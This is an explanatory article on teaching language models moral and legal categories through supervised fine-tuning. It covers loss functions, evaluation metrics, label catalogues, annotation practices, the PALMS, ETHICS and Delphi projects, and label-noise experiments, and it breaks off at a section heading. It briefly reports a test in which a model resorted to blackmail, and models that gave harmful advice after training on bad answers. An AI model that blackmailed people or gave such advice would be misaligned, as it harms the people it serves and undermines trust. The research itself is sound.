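# Teaching language models moral and legal categories from worked examples, and how many examples it takes

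## What it means to teach moral and legal categories by example

Language models can learn to apply a moral or legal category from worked examples. Each example pairs a short case and a question about it with the answer the model should give, called the label. The categories come from a fixed list, the catalogue, and range from everyday ones such as breaking a promise to technical ones such as hearsay, the second-hand statements that rules of evidence mostly keep out of a trial. Social scientists use models trained this way to sort large bodies of text by moral content, and AI researchers use them to measure how well a model predicts ordinary moral judgements. AI companies use the same kind of training to help shape how their commercial assistants behave.

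### A single training pair

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes a case about hearsay in American evidence law from a public collection of legal tasks and pairs it with one that has the opposite label. In the first, a party to a lawsuit wants to show that Tom was in town and calls a witness who testifies that her friend Susan told her so. This is labeled "hearsay" because Susan spoke outside the courtroom and her remark helps the party only if it was true. In the second, the party wants to show that Arthur knew English and offers the fact that he told Bill, in English, that he suspected Mary had robbed the bank. This is not hearsay because the party isn't using Arthur's remark to prove anything about Mary.

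Supervised fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on pairs like these. The starting point can be a base model, which has learned only to continue text, or an assistant that has had other training since. Either way the model processes text as tokens, meaning words and pieces of words, and at every position it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program runs the case and the question through the model, reads off the probability *p* of the label, and computes a loss:

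loss = −ln *p*

If the model gives "hearsay" a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.20. At 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and at 1 it would be zero. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The slope therefore shrinks in size as the answer improves, from 0.7 when *p* is 0.3 to 0.1 when *p* is 0.9.

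Many labels run to more than one token, and for those the loss is an average. For an answer of *T* tokens it is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(token *t* | everything before it)

so a two-token label whose parts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.65. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, explains that the sum normally covers the answer alone, since the user will supply the case. The handbook puts typical step sizes (learning rates) for fine-tuning at 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, roughly a hundredth of those in the original training. Larger steps cost the model general abilities that it already had.

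The loss falls whenever "hearsay" becomes more likely after texts like the first one, whatever feature of the text causes this. The formula doesn't refer to courts or to truth. If every hearsay case in a training set contained the word "told" and no other case did, a model could reach a very low loss by tracking that word. The Arthur case is useful because it also contains "told" but has the other label.

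Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model computes with *W* + γ*BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and γ is a constant. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, *LoRA* (2021) reported that the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and memory use by a factor of three. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and falls behind only when the data exceed what the added matrices can store. Datasets of moral and legal labels are unlikely to reach that limit. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so 130,000 of them carry at most 130,000 bits, while the smallest possible LoRA addition to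 an eight-billion-parameter model has about three million parameters.

A fine-tuned model's score should also be compared with a baseline, usually the score of the same model when it receives only instructions (the prompting baseline). Without that comparison, a high score may reflect what the model could already do before it was trained on labelled cases. The baseline can be hard to beat. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *MoVa* that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on as many as 30,000 labelled texts did not consistently improve on a good prompt when the test texts came from new sources.

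### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model labels correctly. Precision is the share of the cases the model puts in a category that actually belong there, and recall is the share of the category's true members that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen member of the category a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

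These measures can differ widely because most moral categories are rare in ordinary text. One of the datasets Chen and colleagues used has 2,436 paragraphs from ethnographies, fewer than 1% of which concern fairness. A model that always answered "no" would be more than 99% accurate on fairness but have an F1 of zero. Guessing "yes" at random, as often as the category occurs, gives an expected F1 equal to the category's share of the cases, here under 0.01. An F1 of 0.4 can therefore be far above chance, even though it looks low.

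AUC needs a graded score, but the model answers only 1 or 0, so Chen and colleagues computed a score from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. In their example, the log probabilities are −0.36 for "1" and −1.20 for "0", or probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.30. Rescaling these to sum to one gives the case a score of 0.70.

Parts of ETHICS, a large benchmark of moral cases from 2020, use a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. The model gets credit only when it labels every case in a related group correctly. Random guessing gets a group of four right one time in sixteen, or 6.3%, so a score of 60% on these parts is not comparable to 60% ordinary accuracy.

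### The catalogues

A handful of lists recur in this work, most of them borrowed from psychology or philosophy.

| Catalogue | Where it comes from | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral foundations | Moral psychology (Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph) | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity |
| Human values | Cross-cultural surveys (Shalom Schwartz) | Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism |
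| Morality-as-cooperation | Evolutionary accounts of group life (Oliver Scott Curry) | Family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness, property |
| Common morality | Moral philosophy and bioethics (Bernard Gert) | Do not kill, cause pain, disable, deprive of freedom, deprive of pleasure, deceive, break promises, cheat or break the law; do your duty |
| ETHICS | Normative ethics, plus everyday intuition | Justice, virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism, commonsense morality |
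| Legal categories | Statutes and court rules | One test per category; for hearsay, three elements |

The categories differ in kind, so their labels mean different things. A label for a moral foundation or a mode of cooperation records that a text touches on that subject. In the ethnographic dataset, the label "group" applies both to a paragraph that praises someone for sharing food with the group and to one that condemns someone for abandoning it. A model trained on such labels learns to detect when group loyalty is at stake, but it can't learn from the labels alone whether betrayal is wrong. Labels based on Gert's rules go further and record that an action breaks a rule. In the commonsense part of ETHICS, the label is a verdict that the narrator clearly should not have done something, or that the act was not clearly wrong.

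Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built ETHICS from more than 130,000 examples, most of them written by online workers. Each part of the dataset sets a different task. For justice, the model decides whether a reason for treating someone differently is reasonable, or whether a person deserves what the text claims. For virtue ethics, it matches character traits to behaviour, such as dishonesty to a customer who knowingly leaves with too much change. The deontology part covers duties that arise from requests and roles. For example, a person asked to walk the dog can reasonably answer that it went out half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours never walk theirs. *JETHICS* (2025) uses the same five parts as ETHICS for a Japanese dataset.

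In the utilitarian part, the label instead ranks two scenarios by pleasantness. For example, biting into an apple that turns out sour is more pleasant than biting into a laundry pod. The model gives each scenario a number *U* for its pleasantness, and the loss is −ln σ(*U*₁ − *U*₂), where *U*₁ belongs to the more pleasant scenario. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *U*₁ exceeds *U*₂ by 1, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. As before, the loss is a negative log probability, here the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly.

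Legal categories can be defined more precisely than any of these. *LegalBench* (2023), the source of the Tom and Arthur cases, breaks hearsay into three questions: was there a statement, was it made outside court, and is the party introducing it to prove that what it asserts is true? Evidence is hearsay only if all three answers are yes, so *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* could write the test as a logical rule that a program uses to derive the label. Nobody can derive the label "sanctity" that way. *FramingQA* (2026) uses the same three-part test, but acknowledges that it deliberately leaves out the exceptions in real rules of evidence. Other legal concepts have no clear list of elements. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the care that a reasonable person would take, which calls for the same sort of judgement as everyday morality.

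A fixed catalogue can also go out of date. Haidt later proposed liberty as a further foundation, and a classifier built with five outputs has no output for it. With a prompted model, the designer can add the word to the instructions. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini this way on short vignettes written by psychologists, it reached an F1 of 0.97 for liberty, with a single error.

### Cases that fit several categories

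Moral catalogues classify the same act differently. Breaking a promise has its own entry in Gert's list but falls under reciprocity in the morality-as-cooperation questionnaire. Moral foundations theory has no entry for it, and one example in Chen and colleagues' prompts, a sentence about a lawsuit over unkept promises to revive some neighbourhoods, is labelled with fairness, loyalty and authority. A developer who wants a model to recognise broken promises as a separate category would do better to start from Gert's list.

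Overlap within a catalogue is harder to avoid, even in questionnaires whose designers meant each item to measure one category. Chen and colleagues gave the items of three such questionnaires to GPT-4o-mini, with instructions but no fine-tuning, and asked which categories each item involved. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a standard instrument for Schwartz's ten values, the model matched 17 of 40 items to more than one value. It assigned the item about a man who is curious and tries to understand all sorts of things to both self-direction and stimulation. It assigned wanting to be rich to power, achievement and, with a score of 0.5, hedonism. It also matched 12 of 42 items to more than one category in the questionnaire for morality-as-cooperation, and 4 of 30 in the one for the moral foundations.

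Chen and colleagues suggest that distinct items become harder to write as the list of categories grows. The shares rise from 13% with five categories to 29% with seven and 43% with ten, but three questionnaires are weak evidence of a trend. The values items are also about twice as long as the others, and only their prompt included definitions of the categories. Either difference could have produced extra matches. Another limitation is that a language model judged the matches.

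Labels from human annotators show the same pattern, but more weakly. Across the large Twitter, Reddit and news datasets for moral foundations, all ten pairs of foundations occur together more often than chance would predict. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (the two labels always appear together), the pairs range from 0.12 for care and authority to 0.24 for sanctity and loyalty. Among Schwartz's values, hedonism and stimulation reach 0.32 in a dataset of written arguments.

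So the designer of a training set has to choose between one label per case and several. ValueNet, a collection of 21,374 social scenarios, attaches a single value to each, while the moral foundations datasets allow any number of labels, including none. A single label is cheaper to collect and simpler to score, but it makes some defensible answers count as errors. Suppose the label for the curious man is "self-direction", and the model gives "self-direction" and "stimulation" a probability of 0.45 each. The loss is 0.80, and training will push the model away from "stimulation", even though that answer is also reasonable.

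With several labels, the answer is a yes-or-no decision for each category, so annotators make five or ten judgements per case instead of one. There is some evidence that the model benefits from making these decisions together. When Chen and colleagues asked about all five foundations in one prompt, instead of one per prompt, F1 on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. Asking about one foundation while supplying the model's answers for the other four brought a similar gain, which suggests that the other labels themselves help the model. These were prompting experiments, and fine-tuning may not gain as much from the same format, but several labels are still the better default where the catalogue's entries overlap and the budget allows it.

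### Whose answer the label records

The catalogue determines which words can be used as labels, but not who decides which label is correct for a given case. A descriptive target is the label that some group of people judges correct, while a prescriptive target is the label that the developer, or an authority such as a court, wants the model to give.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, drew this distinction for people who label data and tested how much it matters. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful, and its members agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. The second group applied detailed written guidelines and reached 93.7% agreement. The third group judged whether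 a post met the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition to go on, and its agreement was 72.5%, no better than the group giving personal opinions. Telling annotators to apply a standard evidently does little unless they also get detailed guidelines. The 93.7% agreement shows that people could apply the guidelines consistently, but not that the guidelines were right about hate speech.

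Under a prescriptive target, disagreement between annotators means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the remedy is to correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. Under a descriptive target, disagreement may reflect real differences of opinion, which the data are meant to record, but it may also come from carelessness, and the two are hard to tell apart. Röttger and colleagues warn most of all against failing to choose between the targets, because the resulting data neither record the range of opinion nor apply a single policy.

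Delphi, a research system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is the best-known descriptive project. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from white, educated American crowdworkers, converted into questions and answers. Delphi's output is "wrong" for killing a bear, "okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Training on a group's judgements also passes on the group's prejudices. When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on some 8,000 statements of human rights, such as that poor people have the right to own property, it rejected 1.3% of them. The figure fell to 0.2% when they reworded the statements to say that people *should* have these rights, so part of the error came from data that describe the world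 as it is. As a remedy, they tried adding prescriptive elements, including Gert's ten rules as explicit constraints on Delphi's answers.

The labels in the commonsense part of ETHICS are descriptive in the sense used here, because they record what English-speaking annotators agreed on, although Hendrycks and colleagues present it as a test of what ought to be rather than knowledge of what is. Hearsay is prescriptive because the rule decides the label. Arthur's remark would still be labelled "not hearsay" even if most laypeople called it hearsay. A developer can also decide the labels, in place of a court. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, so a label drawn from it records Anthropic's decision, whatever the public thinks.

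### From benchmark classifiers to one stage of training

In 2020 the aim was mostly measurement. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned small models of the time on ETHICS and reported how many held-out cases they got right. The best of them, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a version filtered to remove easy cues. GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, scored 39.3% and 32.3%. Both the scores and the gap they seemed to show between training and prompting are now out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues considered the dataset large enough to test a model's understanding of ethics but too small to teach that understanding.

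Delphi, first released in 2021, was a larger model, with eleven billion parameters, and could answer in free text, but it still essentially returned verdicts on request. It matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of unseen cases from its own dataset. In a later comparison, GPT-4 matched 79.5% without examples. Delphi did better partly because it had trained on judgements from the same source, while GPT-4 had to infer the annotators' habits.

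Developers of commercial assistants have since made the technique one stage of a longer training process. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, supervised fine-tuning is now standard practice and prepares a model for later stages by teaching it the question-and-answer format. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe three stages in the alignment of Anthropic's Claude models. The model first trains on synthetic documents, which are machine-written articles and stories that describe the values in Claude's constitution. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses that the model produces itself. The document stage can change a model's behavior considerably before the model sees any example conversations of the desired conduct. In one experiment, training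 on a large set of documents and stories lowered the rate at which a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

Practitioners differ on how far examples alone can go, but they have different tasks in mind. The No Starch handbook says that supervised fine-tuning is often all a project needs, referring to tasks such as answering customers in a house style, where the examples can resemble the cases the model will later handle. Anthropic wanted conduct that would hold up in situations unlike anything in the training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient for this, and had better results when the training data also explained why one action was better than another.

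## Writing and labelling the examples

Each training example pairs a case with a label, and projects differ in who supplies them. Two OpenAI researchers wrote down the positions they wanted a model to take and hired a writer to answer questions in line with them. The ETHICS project paid online workers to invent cases and other workers to check the labels. The Delphi project built its training set by converting judgements that earlier projects had collected. These choices affect what a model can learn and who can take responsibility for its judgements.

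### Answers written to a stated position

OpenAI published its procedure in 2021. Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, wanted GPT-3 to answer sensitive questions according to a fixed set of values, so their target was prescriptive. Their labels are whole paragraphs instead of verdicts such as "wrong". The procedure has seven steps:

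1. Choose the topics. They picked eight, including health, relationships, injustice and terrorism.
2. Write a position on each topic and give reasons. Under the health position, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, and should oppose unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment. The reasons cite California's law on practising medicine without a licence.
3. Write the questions. There were 80. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy (one asks why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). The other ten aimed at topics on which the model had done badly, for example "What makes a person beautiful?"
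4. Write the answers. A professional writer produced them, at 40 to 340 words each. The researchers supplied an outline for each of the ten targeted questions, and checked and edited the answers to the other seventy.
5. Fine-tune the model on the 80 pairs.
6. Ask the model new questions and have people rate its answers against the positions.
7. Go back to the positions, questions or answers and repair whatever the ratings show to be weak. Solaiman and Dennison did this once.

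The model received only the questions and finished answers, not the outlines. A hired writer can also depart from an outline. For the question "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?", the outline is about referring medical questions to a licensed professional. The finished answer treats the question as a sign of danger and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline, without mentioning a doctor. That is probably the better answer, but the writer chose it rather than following the outline.

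Training was very short. For the largest model, two passes through 80 pairs, with four pairs per update, took only 40 weight updates.

To test whether good prose alone would have the same effect, Solaiman and Dennison built a control set of 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia, matched in length to the written answers. They then compared three versions of GPT-3 (trained on neither set, on the control set, or on the 80 pairs) at eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The test had 40 questions, five per topic, and each model answered each question three times. Three raters, who didn't know which model had produced each answer, scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position.

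The average ratings for the 175-billion-parameter model were:

| Topic | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
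| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The mean rose from 2.88 to 3.92. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists, while the fine-tuned one advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments. The benefit grew with model size. An automatic toxicity scorer placed the control models between the original models and those trained on answers written to match the positions, so clean prose alone helped somewhat, but much less than those answers did. Other abilities declined only slightly. Of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, 12 changed by less than one percentage point, and the largest drop was about two points, in six-digit addition.

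Only six of the 40 test questions resembled anything in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised answers. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that fine-tuning drew out behaviour GPT-3 had already learned from examples in its original training text. If so, training on the 80 pairs mostly made the model favour some of the things it could already do, and the result is poor evidence that 80 pairs could teach a model a category that is new to it.

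The results also have weaknesses. A typical answer about terrorism from the fine-tuned model called it unjustifiable but then excused soldiers who kill civilians. Among the smallest models, the most common descriptive word for Muslims was "Brotherhood" before fine-tuning and "Terrorism" after. GPT-3 in 2021 was also a base model that often rambled or joked in reply to serious questions. Today's assistants are much better before any such fine-tuning, so the same procedure has less to correct.

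### Contrast pairs and relabelling in ETHICS

PALMS relied on one careful writer. ETHICS needed far more examples, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to get usable cases from many unsupervised workers. They required workers to pass a qualification test, then gave those who passed instructions meant to rule out shortcuts a model might take.

The main method was to write contrast pairs, which are two cases that differ in one detail that changes the correct label. For claims about what people deserve, each worker wrote four similar sentences, two reasonable and two unreasonable, with only a few words changed between them. Workers could not use financial words such as "cash" and "coupon". For character traits, workers wrote two similar scenarios that showed different traits, and had to avoid obvious words such as "brag" for arrogance. For requests, a bad excuse had to be relevant but insufficient.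 For example, someone asked to take a shower can reasonably reply that they have just had a bath, but not that they are wearing deodorant.

In several parts of the dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues kept the two cases similar by limiting the edit distance between them, which is the number of character insertions, deletions, replacements or swaps needed to turn one text into the other. When this distance is small, a model can't tell the cases apart by topic, length or general tone.

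Other workers then relabelled the cases. For justice, deontology and the short commonsense scenarios, five people labelled each example, and it stayed in the dataset if at least four agreed. Examples about character traits stayed only if all three labellers agreed. The longer commonsense scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

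Requiring four out of five people to agree is a fairly loose standard. It removes many contested cases, but when opinion is evenly split, at least four of five randomly chosen people will still agree 37.5% of the time. It also removes a few good cases, since one that 90% of people would label the same way fails about 8% of the time. The Reddit threshold is much stricter, although voters on a forum can see how others have judged.

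Relabelling also has a less obvious drawback. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear cases, so they counted "I broke into a building" as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. A model trained on such cases learns how people judge ordinary situations but gets little practice with exceptions, apart from those the workers wrote in deliberately, as they did with the excuses.

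The last step, adversarial filtering, produced a harder test. Hendrycks and colleagues trained two small language models on 80% of the examples, recorded their loss on the remaining 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. The examples with the highest average loss became the Hard Test. On commonsense morality, where guessing gives 50%, the model BERT-base scored 86.5% on the ordinary test and 48.7% on the hard one. RoBERTa-large fell from 90.4% to 63.4%.

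Part of that drop comes from the filtering method. The filter picks cases that two small models got wrong, and one of them was a compressed version of BERT, so BERT-base was likely to fail on the same cases. The filter also tends to pick mislabelled cases, because they produce a high loss too. And because the hardest examples went into the test set, the models did not train on them. The drop is evidence that models were using shallow cues, but it overstates how much they relied on them.

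### Norm Bank: converting older judgements

Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combines four earlier datasets. About 1.5 million of its 1.7 million items are everyday situations with rules of thumb about them, taken from Social Chemistry. Another 144,000 come from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives that each contain a moral and an immoral action. Social Bias Frames added 28,000 items about offensive social media posts, and the commonsense part of ETHICS added 21,000.

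The four sources had different formats, so Jiang and colleagues wrote templates that turned everything into questions and answers. One template uses rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". A program reverses the judgement to get "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". The original statement gets the answer "yes, it is kind" and the reversed one gets "no, it is kind". This produced 478,000 items. About 1.2 million other items describe an action, sometimes with added circumstances or an intention. Each is labelled with a class (positive, negative or up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it is rude". The templates also turn statements into questions, such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?", and vary the punctuation and capital letters so that the model learns to handle untidy input.

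As a result, the 1.7 million training items reflect a smaller number of separate human decisions. Some of the wording is also artificial. The ETHICS cases came with only a two-way label, so Jiang and colleagues picked a phrase for each at random from a handwritten list, and no annotator chose between "bad" and "wrong".

Conversion made it possible to vary the complexity of the cases, which affected accuracy. Training on a mixture of bare actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of bare actions alone that was seven times larger. This is a reason for someone writing new examples to work on circumstances before adding more actions.

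Reusing old data also means relying on its original annotators, who here were mostly white, educated Americans. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to them and took their demographics from the original papers, where those reported any. They also could not go back and ask a different group about the same cases.

### How many wrong answers a model tolerates

Mistakes get into all of these datasets, and PALMS gives an early sign of their effect. In the first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model's output was substandard, about as good as the samples it had learned from, and it also seemed more biased, so Solaiman and Dennison hired a professional. They published no scores for the first attempt, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is plausible because fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce its training answers, including their faults.

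A later experiment varied the share of bad answers directly. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from code, finance, health or law. The share of correct answers ranged from 10% to 90%. The rest were obviously or subtly wrong, as judged by three experts, except in code, where all the errors were obvious. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions. The table gives the share of graded answers that were poor or dangerous.

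| Training data | 10% correct | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, obvious errors | 49% | 29% | 10% | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| Finance, obvious errors | 85% | 58% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Finance, subtle errors | 67% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Health, obvious errors | 77% | 56% | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Health, subtle errors | 84% | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Law, obvious errors | 90% | 41% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
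| Law, subtle errors | 85% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Most of the damage disappears once half the answers are correct. Ouyang and colleagues call the effect of 10–25% wrong answers dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. Their figures support both descriptions, because poor and dangerous answers were rare at that level but excellent answers became much less common. In law, the share of excellent answers fell from 78% for the original model to 9% after fine-tuning on data that was 90% correct. In health, it fell from 92% to 42% when the other 10% of the data was obviously wrong.

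The wrong answers may not have caused this second loss. Ouyang and colleagues never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct data. The "100% correct" point on their graphs is the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning. Perhaps the correct training answers were plainer than what GPT-4o writes by itself, and the model copied their style.

Training on bad answers in one field also affected answers in others. On questions unrelated to law, models trained on legal data that was 10% correct gave harmful replies 29.7% of the time when the errors were obvious and 46.5% when they were subtle. One model trained on bad financial advice recommended pouring water on a pan of burning oil. When half the data was correct, the rate was zero for models trained on either legal or financial data. Models trained on bad code gave no harmful replies at any mix of correct and incorrect data. This is odd because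 Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on insecure code made models misbehave on unrelated questions.

These were paragraphs of advice, and a moral category usually has a short label, for which one can work out what errors should do. Suppose that for one kind of case a share *r* of the labels is correct and the rest all carry the same wrong label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of *p*, its average loss is

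−*r* ln *p* − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = *r*. A fully trained model that always outputs its most probable label will therefore be right whenever *r* is above one half. At 90% correct, its answers would be right but its confidence would be 0.9 where it should be near 1.

Anyone checking a dataset should measure the error rate separately for each kind of case, because scattered errors do much less harm than the same number concentrated in one kind. Suppose that excused breaches make up a tenth of a dataset about promises, and the annotators label all of them as ordinary breaches. The dataset is 90% correct overall, but *r* is zero for excused breaches, and the model will learn to treat them as ordinary ones.

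### The objection to learning ethics from a crowd

All of this assumes that there is a correct label. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, deny that a crowd's judgements can supply one. They criticise the first version of Delphi (2021), but mean their criticism to apply to any model that outputs moral verdicts. They call such models "unsafe at any accuracy".

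One complaint is that many of the judgements aren't about morality. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant or as a Mormon. The allergy and pregnancy cases raise medical questions, and the Mormon case concerns a religious rule. The word "should" is also ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be about the speaker's wishes, goals or obligations, and only the last is an ethical question. The cases are also short texts with little context, and Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently in a moral dilemma when they experienced it in virtual reality rather than reading it.

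Their deeper objection is to averaging. An average of moral judgements can't be checked against the truth, whereas the average of many guesses at an ox's weight comes close to the truth and can be checked by weighing the ox. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on judgements from those places could reproduce it. Societies have changed their minds about slavery and homosexuality through argument, but a model that outputs the average opinion leaves people with nobody to argue with, because no individual holds that opinion and the crowdworkers don't control how their answers are used. They also think that calling the data descriptive doesn't help, because the output "it's wrong" is still a judgement about what people should do.

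Jiang and colleagues included both moral norms and social conventions, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between them. They defend the use of a crowd by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers put moral cases to a variety of people and look for the patterns behind their judgements. They argue that Delphi does this on a large scale and leaves less room for the researchers' own values than a list of rules would. Rawls later added that principles must also be able to correct judgements, with each adjusted in light of the other, a method known as reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi covers only the half of this method that starts from judgements. They don't endorse the judgements in Norm Bank, and say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions.

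The defence of breadth works for etiquette, where it hardly matters which kind of norm an act breaks. Wearing a miniskirt to a funeral, for example, may be rude or disrespectful. The defence doesn't work for an allergic person drinking soy milk, because no norm of either kind forbids it. Delphi does sometimes distinguish danger from wrongdoing, for instance by calling it "dangerous" to mix bleach with ammonia. But the automatic scoring maps about 1,000 such phrases to either positive or negative, so a model would lose no points for confusing the two. A catalogue with named categories is less prone to this problem, since a label such as "breaking a promise" identifies the supposed wrong.

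The appeal to Rawls is weaker than it looks because his procedure produces principles that other people can read and dispute, whereas Delphi has only its eleven billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding the missing principles. First, they had annotators correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, many of them about race, gender and other identities. Adding these corrected answers to the training data nearly halved Delphi's error rate on the human rights statements, to 0.7%. But crowdworkers supplied the corrections too, so the improvement shows the value of choosing better cases, not of letting principles overrule a crowd.

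The second system, which used Gert's rules as constraints, gained 3.7% in accuracy on a set of difficult cases and lost 2.0% on Norm Bank. However, it gave Delphi's own verdict three times the weight of any single rule. The correct answers for the difficult cases came from a majority of five annotators, so an answer that followed a rule but contradicted the majority would have counted as an error.

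Talat and colleagues overstate the claim that a model of moral judgement can't be descriptive. Whether it is descriptive depends largely on the question it is asked. "It's wrong" is a verdict, but when Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, they asked whether most people would believe a statement is reasonable. The answer to that is a claim about people, which a survey can show to be false. A developer who wants a descriptive model can name the population in every question to avoid presenting an average judgement as the truth, though some users will still take the answer as advice.

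The objection holds for a prescriptive target, and crowd judgements are then the wrong source of labels. The PALMS procedure suits that purpose better because each position has named authors and stated reasons, and critics can challenge it directly. Its drawback is that two researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, replaced the crowd. They acknowledge that their positions come from an American perspective and that no single body should settle such questions for everyone. Outsiders also can't inspect most of the data, because OpenAI withheld the 70 broad questions and their answers.

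### Six items for "breaking a promise"

Suppose a developer applies these lessons to a small set of items, wanting a model to recognise broken promises, and has chosen a prescriptive target with written guidelines. The question for every item is "Did the narrator break a promise, and if so, was there an adequate excuse?" The possible labels are "breach", "excused breach" and "no breach".

| Case | Label | Reason for including it |
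|---|---|---|
| I told Dana I would drive her to her exam, so she turned down another lift. That morning I stayed in bed because I was tired. | Breach | A commitment counts even without the word "promise", and tiredness is a relevant but insufficient excuse. |
| I told Dana I might drive her to her exam, so she turned down another lift. That morning I stayed in bed because I was tired. | No breach | Contrast pair with the case above. The narrator made no commitment, though staying in bed may still have been inconsiderate. |
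| I promised my brother I would return his drill by Sunday. On Saturday he told me to keep it another week. I returned it on Wednesday. | No breach | The person who received the promise can release the narrator from it. |
| I promised my brother I would return his drill by Sunday. On Saturday my wife told me to keep it another week. I returned it on Wednesday. | Breach | Contrast pair with the case above. The narrator's wife can't give permission on the brother's behalf. |
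| I promised Sam I would be at the cinema by seven. On the way I stopped to help an injured cyclist until the ambulance came, and I missed the film. | Excused breach | The narrator did break the promise, but an emergency outweighs a film. |
| I told my new boss that I had once run a marathon. I have never run one. | No breach | This is a lie about the past. It belongs under "deceive" in Gert's list, and it stops the model from using "breach" for all bad conduct. |

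The two cases about the lift differ by an edit distance of five characters, and the two about the drill by six. The word "promised" appears in three cases, each with a different label, so a model can't reliably predict the label from that word alone. The cinema case should also have a partner, in which the narrator stops to film the cyclist and the label changes to "breach". Otherwise the model might learn that any mention of an accident excuses the narrator. The reasons in the right-hand column are for the annotators, and the model would see only the case, the question and the label.

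The case with "might" is the most likely to divide annotators, because Dana relied on the offer and some people will think the narrator owed her the lift. It could easily drop out of the dataset under the ETHICS rule, which requires four out of five annotators to agree. If the target is prescriptive, the developer should keep the case and settle the point in the guidelines, for instance by stating that "might" never creates a promise, however much the other person relies on it.

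## How many examples are enough

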